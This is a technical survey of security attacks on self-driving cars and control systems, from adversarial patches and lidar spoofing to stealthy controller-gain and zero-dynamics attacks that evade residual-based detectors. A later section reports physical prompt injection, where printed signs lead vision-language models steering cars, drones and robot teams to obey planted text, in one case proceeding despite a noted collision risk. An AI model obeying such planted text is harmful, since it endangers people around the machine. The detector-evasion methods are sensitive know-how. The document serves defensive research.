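Some patterns hardly look like attacks. Sato and colleagues designed road patches that resemble dirt. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports that the patches could pull a car with automated lane centring out of its lane before a driver had time to react. Another team painted three white dots, which a car misidentified as lane markings and followed into the opposite lane.

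Light can make a vision model misread a road sign, even if no one touches the sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a test in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the model read it as 80. It also describes reflective patches that work only in a car's headlights at night, so an inspector who checked the sign by day would probably see nothing wrong.

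### Prepared in advance or computed on the move

An attacker who prints a patch can use as much computing time as they have available to design it, but can't adjust it once a car approaches. They therefore optimise the pattern over many distances, angles and lighting conditions, a method called expectation over transformation. Because the pattern has to work reasonably well in all of them, it may not be the best one for any single view.

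Timing a false signal and calculating it during the attack are separate demands on an attacker. A lidar spoofer has to time its pulses while the car moves, but can work out the shape of the fake object beforehand. Other attacks must be calculated as they happen, from data the attacker may not have. One published attack uses false satellite positioning data to distort how a car corrects its lidar scans, but it requires the victim's own lidar data, which Zhang and colleagues think a remote attacker is unlikely to get.

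*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes JackZebra, an attack in which a car drives ahead of the victim and displays patches calculated in advance. During the drive, the attacker's software estimates the victim's state and picks the patch that will steer it along the attacker's chosen route. Choosing from a prepared set takes far less computing than designing a new pattern for each video frame. But the attacker has to stay in front of the victim for the whole trip and obey the traffic rules so that the victim does too.

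JackZebra is meant to take the victim to a destination the attacker chooses. The car might never leave its safe set, but an attack on a robotaxi could amount to kidnapping.

*AD²* (2026) found that interfering with only some of the camera frames was enough to degrade driving significantly in the CARLA driving simulator. The paper also presents a detector for such interference, but tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. It left out better-informed attackers on the grounds that they would have to produce very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns despite background noise. That argument is reasonable for attackers transmitting from a distance, but weaker for those who can put a device close to the camera.

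### What the attacker knows about the model

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use this to improve a patch step by step without testing it on the car.

A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. One approach is to alter the input repeatedly, query the model each time, and keep the changes that help the attack. In the strictest version, the attacker sees only the final answer, such as "no sign", without a confidence score. Querying a real car is slower than querying a copy of its software, because each drive past a sign gives only one result.

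A transfer attack needs no queries to the car's model. The attacker designs a patch to fool a fully known public surrogate model and hopes it also fools the car's model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, consider this the most realistic assumption for commercial cars, because manufacturers don't publish their models.

Knowing the model is different from knowing the car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, rate the two separately. They searched for work published between January 2017 and January 2024, found 9,748 papers and narrowed them down to 21 that attacked a learned model and reported a failure of the whole vehicle. Their 12 categories cover:

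- the type of vehicle, the model attacked and the driving system around it
- the scenario the attack needs and the object or data the attacker alters
- the attacker's capability and knowledge, and whether the attack happens in training or in use
- how specific the attack and the intended failure are
- the result in the model and the result on the road.

The most common attacker in these papers has full knowledge of the model but knows almost nothing about the rest of the car. That combination would fit a manufacturer that puts a public detector inside a secret system, but not one that trains its own detector. Only four papers assumed that the model was a black box to the attacker. Nearly all the attacks on cars that combine several types of sensor needed full knowledge of the model.

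Of the 21 papers, 13 describe attacks on perception, seven on models that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and one on prediction and planning. None describes an attack on localisation or control. The taxonomy leaves out attacks that corrupt a sensor without exploiting a learned model, such as ordinary satellite spoofing, so the lack of localisation attacks doesn't show that localisation is safe. The taxonomy also includes only papers that report a vehicle failure, so it can't show how often attacks succeed.

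Most of the papers used simulators. Many didn't state their threat model, so Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues had to infer it from how the attack worked. Some of the resulting labels are debatable. For example, the researchers classify one study of printed stop-sign patches as an inside attack, in which the attacker changes the model's input directly, although someone could put the patches on a sign without breaking into the system.

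### From a fake car to a hard brake

Zhang and colleagues' graphs show the conditions an attack must meet for a sensor error to affect how the vehicle drives. Each arrow from one error to the next carries a condition, such as how precise the error must be, how many frames it must last or how close it must appear. The fake car created by lidar spoofing must pass through five stages.

1. **Detection.** The detector has to interpret the false laser points as a vehicle.
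2. **Fusion.** The car compares this detection with its camera, which sees an empty road. The fake survives only if the lidar outweighs the camera.
3. **Tracking.** The tracker links detections from one frame to the next and ignores brief errors. The fake has to appear in many frames, though not in all of them.
4. **Prediction.** The fake has to move, and its track has to be steady enough for the software to extend its path into the future.
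5. **Planning.** If the predicted path crosses the car's own path at close range, the planner brakes hard.

Tracking filters out a fake that appears for only one frame, but once it starts following a fake, it fills in the frames where the fake is missing. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames as only moderately continuous, and tracking can raise that rating to high.

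Small design choices in a driving system can make an attack fail. Earlier research attacked a learned predictor that Baidu's Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo may also make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. One published attack depends on small errors in a parked car's position growing into a false prediction of movement, but Apollo wouldn't predict a parked car's movement.

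The fusion step has had the least testing. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, only four had been tested on a system that combines sensors. Most published success rates come from systems without redundant sensors, so redundancy may be a stronger or weaker defence than it appears.

The review refers to 38 categories of attack, although its summary table numbers only 34. It also proposes 12 threats that earlier work had missed, mostly by combining sensors or by letting an error in one part of the software spread to another. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on recorded driving data:

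- They switched a nearby vehicle's label between car and motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker dropped the car and its history, so the software stopped predicting where it would go.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. The combined detector then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
- They shifted the car's own position by less than a metre. The software then predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

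These results show that the errors can spread, but the tests used recorded data, so no car braked or swerved in response. The researchers also inserted the errors in software instead of producing them with a laser or transmitter.

They also asked 15 specialists in autonomous-vehicle security to check the graphs, each reviewing one for a paper they had written or knew well. The reviews covered 13 of the 38 categories. On each of six measures of correctness, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct. Only 53% approved of how the graphs represented uncertainty, a serious weakness for anyone using them to estimate risk. Because the experts checked the graphs only against papers, the study supports the graphs as summaries of published attacks but can't confirm that the attacks would work.

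### Does fooling the detector make the car misbehave?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often the same attacks fooled a detector and how often they made a simulated car fail to stop. They printed altered stop signs from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the detection rates into a simulator with a tracker, a planner and controls. The most effective patch hid the sign from its detector in 71.2% of cases, averaged over distance, but the simulated car still stopped at the line in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

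The average did not show at what distances the patches worked. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One patch worked well at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, early enough for the car to stop.

The researchers' reply was to design better patches. They started from the geometry of a camera with focal length f. A sign of width L at distance D appears in the image with size

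s = fL / D

As the car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears to grow slowly at first and then faster, so the number of frames showing it at size s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier designers gave every size equal weight, which overemphasized close views. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by 1/s² and ignored distances too short for the car to stop.

The new patches made the car run the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, while the old ones never did. The rate ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the speed and the detector. Each of the two changes alone added only 20 to 28 percentage points, so the attacker needed both to reach 70%. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because they were poorly designed, and a manufacturer can't treat those failures as proof that its cars are safe.

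The old patches' zero success rate also depended on how hard the car braked. In simulations at 35 mph with gentler braking, an old patch made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. With harder braking, both rates fell to zero. A patch that is harmless to one car can therefore endanger another that has weaker brakes or a lower limit on how hard it brakes.

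Pedestrians fared worse even before the pattern was redesigned. An existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. These results come from the study most often cited as evidence that fooling the detector doesn't matter, so that conclusion is too broad.

Attacks succeeded less often in tests on real cars. At a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented tests of four popular cars from 2023 and 2024, using altered stop signs and 25 mph signs in a car park. With three attack methods and two surrogate models, they had 30 combinations to test, and they tried each one three times. Only two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between models.

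| Test | Detector fooled | Effect on the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Original stop-sign patches, simulated car | 5.2–71.2% | Ran the sign in 0% of runs |
| Redesigned patches, simulated car | 62.3–87.8% | Ran the sign in 10–100% of runs |
| Transferred patches, four commercial cars | 51.6% on average in the original papers | Sign missing from the display in 6.67% of combinations |

The last row measures what appeared on the dashboard, not how the car moved. The cars travelled at only 5 mph, in bright afternoon sun. Two patches succeeded, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and each worked three times out of three. The other three models resisted every patch, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for any one driver.

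Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to create a fake sign has to succeed only once.

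Suppose the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability x at each one. If the chances are independent,

P(real sign stays hidden) = xᵐ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five chances and x = 50%, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and a fake sign 96.9%. Both attacks would score 50% in a detector test. The calculation reversed the ranking of two attacks from the same earlier paper when it was applied to measured data. The hiding attack had fooled its detector about three times as often as the fake-sign attack, but its estimated success against the whole system was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the fake sign.

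Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car that didn't store stop signs in memory resisted every patch, and the car that failed did store them. The differences between cars probably also come from their detection models, which the researchers couldn't inspect. The formula's independence assumption is also doubtful, since a patch that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 18. If the assumption is wrong, the formula underestimates how often a good hiding attack succeeds.

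Other reports of successful attacks are consistent with these results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving, which is compatible with the 2025 tests, where one model among several was vulnerable. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for images that look distorted except from a particular angle, and says they work against different detectors. But that rate describes perception, and the stop-sign simulations show that such a rate can differ greatly from the attack's effect on the car's behavior.

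The gap between the two rates should shrink when there are fewer steps between the camera and the steering. A lane-centring system acts on each new estimate of the lane, and usually has no remembered sign or second object to correct a wrong one. In a car where one learned model does most of the driving, there may be no separate detector to measure. JackZebra and the *AD²* study both attacked such models, measured the driving itself and found large effects. Both used simulation, and JackZebra also used a small model car, so the results are weak evidence about a full-size robotaxi that also checks its path with lidar and radar.

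## Which component is attacked, and what control it gives

An attacker who has broken into a car can change the messages, software or settings that turn sensor readings into motion, without having to fool the sensors. How much control this gives depends on the component attacked. A forged steering command can move the wheels within milliseconds, whereas an altered object-detection model may have no effect until the car encounters a pedestrian.

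The timings in the table are approximate, because they depend on how often each part of the system updates.

| Target | Effect on motion | How soon it shows | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-vehicle messages | Car steers or brakes against the controller's command, or the controller acts on a false reading | Milliseconds for a command, seconds or longer for a slowly growing false reading | Message authentication; residual |
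| Localisation | Car drives to one side of its lane or takes a wrong turning | Seconds | Comparison of map position with lane markings |
| Planning | Car accurately follows a dangerous path, or stops for no reason | Seconds for a path, minutes for a route | Separate check of the path against the road and nearby vehicles |
| Control software | Car steers or brakes wrongly on a correct path | One control cycle | Limits on commands and on how fast they change |
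| Actuators | Wheels or valves don't follow the command | Almost at once | Residual; position sensor on the actuator |
| Stored models | Car misses or mislabels objects | When it next meets an affected object | Comparison with a trusted copy |
| Controller settings | Car overcorrects or responds too weakly | About a second to several minutes | Test of new settings before use |

### When the residual reveals an attack

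Suppose an attacker adds a(k) to the steering command on its way to the wheels, so that ũ(k) = u(k) + a(k), but does not tamper with the sensors. The estimator predicts the car's next state from u(k), but the car moves according to ũ(k). A jammed steering motor produces the same kind of mismatch. The prediction is wrong by B a(k), and the residual normally grows within a few steps. The alarm may still come too late, because the car has to move the wrong way before its sensors can detect the error.

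A false plan causes no such mismatch. If an attacker changes the planned path so that it crosses into the opposite lane, the controller follows the new path and the car moves as the estimator predicts, so the residual stays small. To detect this attack, the car needs a separate check that compares the path with the road edges and nearby vehicles, using data that the attacker can't also change.

A slow drift in the car's computed position can stay below the alarm threshold. The car could detect the drift by comparing its map position with the lane markings in its camera images, as long as it doesn't use the false position to find those markings.

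### Steering errors measured on a research car

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, by Nguyen and colleagues, compares how far each attack disturbed the steering of a small wheeled robot, the Yahboom X3. A vision model, ResNet-18, takes the lower half of each image and outputs the point on the road to aim for. A simple controller then turns the point's horizontal position into a steering command.

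The team ran each attack ten times. They measured steering deviation as the difference from the average steering value in normal driving, using the robot's own steering scale rather than degrees.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Extra processing time | Frame rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Steering output replaced | 0.723 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Image altered by a ten-step calculation | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
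| Image replaced with a synthetic road | 0.342 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| False lane markings projected on the road | 0.274 | −6.5% | −4.0% |
| Image altered by a one-step calculation | 0.272 | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Noise added to the image | 0.196 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | 25.3% | 74.8% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 | 1,317% | 75.4% |

Replacing the steering output raised the average deviation to about 40 times its normal value, but the result varied greatly between runs (95% confidence interval 0.226 to 1.220). This is the only attack whose steering effect the paper doesn't mark as statistically significant. The ranking at the top of the table is therefore less certain than the averages suggest.

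The two attacks that calculated changes to the image could change each colour value by up to roughly 57 of its 255 levels, which a person would probably notice. Their results are therefore weak evidence about attacks that have to look normal to a passer-by.

Dropped and delayed frames had a small effect on steering, but the effect may be larger at road speeds. If a camera that takes 30 frames a second loses 75% of them, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels about 27 centimetres between the remaining frames, while a car moving at 15 metres a second travels 2 metres.

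The robots' built-in safety limits rarely stopped the attacks on the steering output. Large changes triggered them in only 1.8% of trials, a figure that must come from more runs than the ten in the table. Nguyen and colleagues suggest authenticating commands at the controller, limiting how fast the steering can change and comparing each command with the model's original output, but they tested none of these defences. They also didn't measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, so the table compares only disturbances to the steering.

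### Decisions and data paths in Autoware

A full driving system has far more places where a false value could matter. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the source code of 185 Autoware packages without running it. They found 1,375 candidate decision rules, which are places where the code chooses, for example, whether to stop, give way or switch to emergency mode. Planning, where most driving decisions happen, contained 1,161 of them, and control contained 203. These numbers count places where an attacker's data could have an effect, not flaws.

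The code also contained 2,274 checks on data. Of these, 1,789 compared a number with a range or threshold, but only 22 tested whether data was too old and only 6 tested whether a number was valid at all. These low counts give a reviewer a good place to start, but they don't prove that the data goes unchecked, because a single check where data enters the system can protect a lot of code further on.

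A follow-up study, *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), lists 18 classes of weakness in driving software, including missing checks for "not-a-number" (NaN), a special value that computers use for the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. A range check can miss NaN because it is neither greater nor less than any number. If a steering angle is NaN, tests for whether it is above the maximum or below the minimum are both false, and the invalid value continues towards the steering.

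If a sensor's messages stop arriving, a program may keep using the last one, and the car will steer by a position it has already left. The program has to check the time of each message to tell a steady reading from a failed sensor. Another class in the list covers safety limits that someone can change while the system runs. An attacker who raises the maximum steering angle this way doesn't have to get past the check that enforces it.

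The analysis of Autoware also found 482 paths from an outside input to an output that affects safety. One path starts with the signal that an external emergency stop sends regularly to show it is still connected, passes through the package that approves vehicle commands, and ends at the car's emergency command.

Such a path doesn't prove that an attacker can reach the actuators. The method is heuristic and works on whole packages. It links an input a package receives to a safety-related output it sends, without fully tracing whether the input can affect the output. Even if it can, a check in between may reject the false value.

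The attacker also has to be able to send the input. Autoware runs on ROS 2, software that passes messages between a robot's programs. By default, ROS 2 accepts messages from any program that can connect to its network, but operators can turn on authentication. The car's electronic control units (ECUs) may also apply their own limits, which can't be found by analyzing Autoware's code.

To check whether the candidate weaknesses were real, Haque and colleagues selected 740 sites in the code and had two language models write small test programs to feed each one malformed data. They confirmed no weaknesses, but the experiment didn't rule out the candidates either, because only 652 of the 2,960 programs ran, and most of those tested stand-in code that the models had written to replace parts of Autoware. All 37 crashes happened in the stand-in code.

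Language models did better at pointing to suspicious code. In the follow-up, their best result was finding 35 of the 46 places that Autoware's developers later fixed, while four conventional analysis tools together found one. Part of this success came from the number of warnings, since the same number placed at random in the same code would have matched about 38% of the places. The team tried to reproduce 187 of the findings and confirmed none, mostly because 173 of the test programs didn't compile.

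Both studies used Codestral 22B and gpt-oss 20B, small models that anyone can download. These models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so their trouble building tests is a poor guide to what a well-equipped attacker or defender could do.

### Stored models and configuration files

An attacker who can write to a car's storage can alter the model that recognises objects, or the configuration files that set how the software uses it. One of these files may set the minimum confidence score at which the car treats an object as a pedestrian. Raising that minimum could stop the car from braking for a pedestrian, even though its sensors, messages and control software all work normally.

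Tsai and colleagues tested a defence on a QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle. The car's computer regularly hashed the model and its configuration files, producing a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes when any part of a file changes. If the hash differed from a trusted one, the car switched to a backup perception module and restored the original files. The check caught every alteration at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres a second. In one run, the car detected a change within 0.030 seconds and restored the files in another 0.002 seconds. In a different run, it kept driving after the attack and stopped correctly at a stop sign ten seconds later.

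Detection isn't always quick. The team tested intervals of one, three and five seconds between checks, and an attacker who alters a file just after a check may go undetected for nearly the whole interval. In five seconds, the QCar at its top test speed travels almost 9 metres, and a taxi at 50 km/h travels about 70. The defence could close this gap by checking a file every time the software loads it.

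A hash check also can't detect a model that was already malicious when the manufacturer recorded the trusted hash, and it doesn't suit settings that are supposed to change while the car is driving, because they have no single correct version to compare against.

### An AI agent that tunes the controller

In *Stable but Unsafe*, Eslami and Yu (2026) study controllers that receive such settings from an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to choose actions and may draw on tools, stored memory and outside data. For example, the agent might adjust how strongly a car steers back towards the lane centre. Its settings reach the controller through the parameter channel, which can carry feedback gains, target values, or weights that set how the controller balances one aim against another.

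Feedback gains are an attractive target because they affect every command. An attacker who replaces the gain matrix L in u(k) = −L x̂(k) changes how the car responds to every later error. Eslami and Yu extend the three-part attacker model of Teixeira and colleagues to attacks on these gains, and assume the attacker knows the vehicle's equations and its current gains.

The ordinary residual doesn't respond to this change. Let e(k) be the error in the estimator's prediction:

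e(k) = x(k) − x̂pred(k)

Ignoring random noise, the residual is r(k) = C e(k). After the estimator corrects itself, the error at the next step is

e(k+1) = [A x(k) + B u(k)] − [A x̂(k) + B u(k)] = A (I − K C) e(k)

where I is the identity matrix and K is the estimator's own gain. The two B u(k) terms cancel because the estimator uses the same command as the car. The feedback gain L affects the motion only through u(k), so it disappears from the error and from the residual. Noise adds random terms, but none of them contains L.

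This result holds only if the estimator receives the command the controller actually sends, as it usually does. If a separate computer predicted the car's motion using the old gain, its predictions would soon be wrong and its residual would grow. The result also assumes that the car follows linear equations. In a violent swerve the tyres would no longer behave linearly and the residual would probably rise, but only after the swerve had begun.

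The sensors still measure the swerve correctly, so a simple limit on the distance from the lane centre would detect the attack, but only after the car had started to move off course. A defence that acts earlier has to check the gain itself.

### How a stable controller can still be dangerous

The obvious test of a new gain is whether it keeps the car stable. If the estimate is accurate and there is no noise, the control loop follows

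x(k+1) = M x(k), with M = A − B L

The spectral radius ρ(M) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of M. If it is below 1, every deviation decays to zero. Eslami and Yu assume that both the agent and the controller apply this test and reject any gain that fails it.

The test guarantees what happens eventually, but a deviation can grow a great deal first. A system with two quantities shows how:

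x₁(k+1) = 0.9 x₁(k) + 10 x₂(k)

x₂(k+1) = 0.9 x₂(k)

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system passes. If it starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₂ shrinks by 10% at each step but keeps adding to x₁, which reaches about 39 after nine steps before it starts to fall. If x₁ were a car's distance from the lane centre, the car would have left the road long before x₁ settled.

The largest possible growth is

Γ(M) = max over k ≥ 0 of ‖Mᵏ‖

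where ‖ ‖ measures the most a matrix can stretch any vector. Eslami and Yu use one mathematical bound on stability and another on this growth.

The Bauer–Fike bound limits how far a change in M can move the spectral radius:

ρ(M + Δ) ≤ ρ(M) + κ(V) ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the change in M, V is the matrix of M's eigenvectors, and κ(V) = ‖V‖ ‖V⁻¹‖, which is large when some eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction. If the right-hand side is below 1, the changed system is guaranteed to be stable.

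The Kreiss bound puts the largest growth between two limits:

𝒦(M) ≤ Γ(M) ≤ e n 𝒦(M)

In this formula, e is about 2.718 and n is the number of quantities in the state. The Kreiss constant 𝒦(M) is the largest value of (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖ over all complex numbers z with |z| > 1. It is large when a tiny change to M could push the magnitude of an eigenvalue well past 1.

The case study simulates the sideways speed and position, turning rate and roll of a vehicle with front and rear steering. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds and receives a new gain every second. With the normal gain, the spectral radius is 0.854 and the largest growth is 3.07.

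In the first attack, one malicious update replaces the gain. The spectral radius rises only to 0.908, so the gain passes the stability test, but the largest growth jumps to 244.3, about 79.5 times the normal value. The peak comes one second after the change. The Kreiss constant is 125.4, which puts the largest growth between 125.4 and 1,364. The change is far too large for the Bauer–Fike bound to certify the gain as stable, but calculating the eigenvalues directly can.

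The second attack changes the gain slightly at every update, gradually reducing the stability margin. The Bauer–Fike bound guarantees only two safe updates. In simulation, the system became unstable after 138 seconds when the gain drifted in one direction and after 149 seconds in another. The bound is therefore valid, but it greatly underestimates how long the system stays stable. The stability test would reject the gain at the end of this drift, but until then it would accept a controller that was steadily getting worse.

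The growth of 244.3 combines speeds, distances and angles, so it isn't a distance in metres. It applies to the worst possible starting error, and the simulation leaves out the limits of real tyres and steering. Eslami and Yu argue that such a swing could take a vehicle out of its lane, which is plausible, but they didn't simulate a lane or a collision. They found the malicious gain by trying 1,000 random candidates, so there may be more harmful ones.

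A proposed monitor would track both the stability margin, 1 − ρ(M), and the largest growth, Γ(M), and reject any gain that pushes Γ(M) above a set limit. For a system with four quantities, a computer can calculate both almost instantly. The proposal doesn't include tests of how well the monitor works or how often it would reject useful gains.

Limiting how much the gain can change in one update would also have stopped the first attack, which changed the gain by almost as much as its original value. The second attack would stay within that limit because each of its steps is about 500 times smaller. A controller would therefore also need to test each new gain.

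### A bad gain with a valid signature

An attacker can change a gain on its way from the agent to the controller, or corrupt the agent so that it produces a bad gain. The car responds the same way to both, but the defences are different.

Authentication stops the change in transit, because an altered gain fails the controller's signature check. The controller could also send back the gain it received so that the agent can compare it with the one it sent. However, an attacker who controls the connection in both directions could forge that reply unless the controller signs it.

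A corrupted agent's signature is still valid and the gain it sends arrives unaltered, so the controller has to check whether the gain is safe, whoever sent it.

An attacker may be able to corrupt an agent without breaking into its computer. Eslami and Yu mention, but don't demonstrate, two ways to do this: false entries in the agent's memory and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads as part of its work. Several groups have tested indirect prompt injection on robots and driving systems, where the material can be a sign on a wall.

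### Machines that obey text in their surroundings

Some robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, to decide what to do next. These models can read and follow signs, which is useful when a road is closed but also lets an attacker send commands without touching the machine.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robotic car. Another vehicle stood in front of the car, so the correct command was to stop, and a printed sign was meant to make the model tell the car to proceed. The threat model assumes a black-box attacker who also knows the model's instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong command in 87.76% of tests with the sign on the other vehicle, 92.5% with the sign to one side, and 4.28% with no sign. For InternVL, an open model, the rates in the same order were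 54.29%, 42.14% and 17.40%.

In some cases, GPT-4o described the risk of a collision and then told the car to go ahead because of the sign. The model had recognised the obstacle correctly, so a better object detector wouldn't have prevented the error. A separate emergency brake that measured the distance ahead would probably have stopped the car regardless of the sign. The team scored the model's commands on photographs taken under different conditions, so the percentages don't count collisions.

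In another test, a simulated drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no attack, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign. This test included the drone's flight, so it is better evidence of a physical effect than the photographs.

Not every sign works, and models differ greatly in how often they act on text they see. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested seven models with both helpful and misleading text in images. In one comparison, GPT-4o acted on 65% of the helpful messages and 8% of the misleading ones. The newer GPT-5 acted on 3.7% of the helpful messages and none of the misleading ones, although it could read the text. It resisted the attack mainly by ignoring what it read, which would be dangerous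 on a road with a genuine warning sign. Much of the study used image-editing tasks, so these percentages don't predict how often a robot would obey a sign.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between reading a note and obeying it, in robotic sorting. It tests 20 written notes in three scene layouts, with three phrasings of the user's command. The attack rarely succeeded unless the model mentioned the note in its reasoning, but models often mentioned a note and still did the original job. One tested defence hides text from the model before it plans. In a car, this would also hide temporary speed limits and road-closure notices.

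Chang and colleagues instead added two AI components, one to extract instructions from the scene and another to judge whether the machine should follow them. With both in place, every model acted on at most 3.3% of misleading messages. The four commercial models still followed at least 97% of the helpful ones, but the open model DeepSeek-VL followed only 38%. How well the defence works therefore depends on the model, and a manufacturer would have to test how often its own system follows misleading messages and how often it ignores helpful ones.

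*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes an attack in which material in the surroundings leads a robot to break its safety rules. The robot could then, for example, injure people, destroy objects or damage itself. As with the sign attacks, the attacker never communicates directly with the robot.

One piece of malicious text can also affect several robots. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, studied a simulated kitchen in which a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose actions for a team of robots. The model received every robot's observations in one shared prompt, so malicious text in one robot's observations could change what the others did. Under attack, the robots took harmful actions, such as breaking objects they needed, and completed less of their assigned work. Giving each robot a separate call to the model reduced the harmful actions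 but didn't eliminate them.

The researchers describe their success rates as an upper limit because they inserted the text directly into the model's input instead of having a camera read it, and because the system had no safety filters. In a real warehouse, a robot might misread a note or never see it. But if one robot read it and shared a planner with the rest, the attacker wouldn't have to get a message to the others.

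## What the attacker knows, can read and can change

Two attackers who break into the same plant network can pose very different threats. One may only be able to block messages, while the other has the engineering drawings, reads every sensor and can rewrite the commands to the pumps. Teixeira and colleagues compare attackers along three axes, which together form an "attack space":

- prior system knowledge, meaning what the attacker knows about the plant, its controller and its anomaly detector before the attack
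- disclosure resources, the data channels the attacker can read
- disruption resources, the channels the attacker can alter or block, and any physical parts within reach, such as a tap on a tank.

An eavesdropper has only disclosure resources, which let it read data but not change it. Reading data doesn't disturb the process, but the recordings may make a later attack possible. An attacker who replaces a controller's gains also fits this scheme, with the parameter channel as the disruption resource. The scheme doesn't include the attacker's computing power.

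### The attack policy and the alarm

At each step, the attacker's changes depend on what they know and what they have read so far:

a(k) = g(𝒦, ℐ(k))

Here a(k) is the attack vector, which lists every change the attacker makes at step k to commands, sensor readings or the process itself. In this section, 𝒦 is the attacker's prior knowledge, which may be inaccurate, not the estimator gain K or the Kreiss constant. ℐ(k) is all the data the attacker has read up to step k. The policy g computes a(k) from 𝒦 and ℐ(k). Disruption resources determine which entries of a(k) the attacker can make nonzero.

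An attacker who can't read anything has an empty ℐ(k) and has to work out the whole sequence of changes beforehand from 𝒦 alone.

The alarm threshold is τ = δ + m, where δ covers the residual that noise and small modelling errors produce in normal operation, and the margin m keeps false alarms rare. A stealthy attack has to keep the size of the residual, ‖r(k)‖, below τ at every step.

Whether an attack passes this test depends partly on the noise at the time, so Teixeira and colleagues also use a stricter test that depends only on the attack. In a linear system, the residual is the sum of a normal part and a part rᵃ(k) that the attack causes. As long as the normal part stays within δ, an attack with ‖rᵃ(k)‖ < m can't trigger the alarm. The attacker succeeds if the state leaves the safe set S while the attack remains stealthy.

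### What five attacks require

| Attack | Prior knowledge | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | None | Nothing | Blocks sensor or command channels |
| Replay | None for recording and playback | The channels to replay | The same channels, plus a physical action or command that does the damage |
| Zero-dynamics | Exact model of the plant | Nothing | Commands to all actuators |
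| Bias injection | Long-run effect of a constant error on the plant and detector | Nothing | Some commands, some readings or both |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector | All commands and readings | All commands and readings |

A replay attacker records sensor readings while the plant runs normally and later sends them in place of the current ones. The attacker doesn't need a model of the plant, because the recorded readings are real. They agree with one another and contain the right amount of noise. If the plant is still supposed to be in the same condition as when the recording was made, they also agree with the estimator's predictions. The attacker does need a lot of access. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2024) specifies access to all the sensors. An attacker who can replay only a few sensors has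 to know enough about the plant to do damage that won't change the other sensors' readings.

Zero-dynamics attacks exploit a blind spot in the plant. In some plants, a particular pattern of commands moves part of the process while its effects on the sensors cancel out. The pattern has the form a(k) = νᵏ d, where d sets how the attacker divides the change between the actuators and ν is the factor by which it grows at each step. The attack stays hidden if some direction x₀ in the state satisfies

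A x₀ + B d = ν x₀ and C x₀ = 0

The attack then shifts the state by νᵏ x₀, but the sensor readings don't change because C νᵏ x₀ is zero. If the absolute value of ν is below 1, the hidden shift shrinks toward zero. If it is above 1, the shift grows until something overflows, runs dry or reaches its mechanical limit.

A process with two quantities shows how this works. The sensor reports only x₁:

x₁(k+1) = 0.5 x₁(k) + x₂(k) + a(k)

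x₂(k+1) = 0.1 x₂(k) − a(k)

If a(k) = −x₂(k), the last two terms in the first line cancel and x₁ stays at zero. The second line becomes x₂(k+1) = 1.1 x₂(k), so the hidden quantity grows about a hundredfold in 48 steps. The attacker can calculate x₂ at every step from the model, without measuring it.

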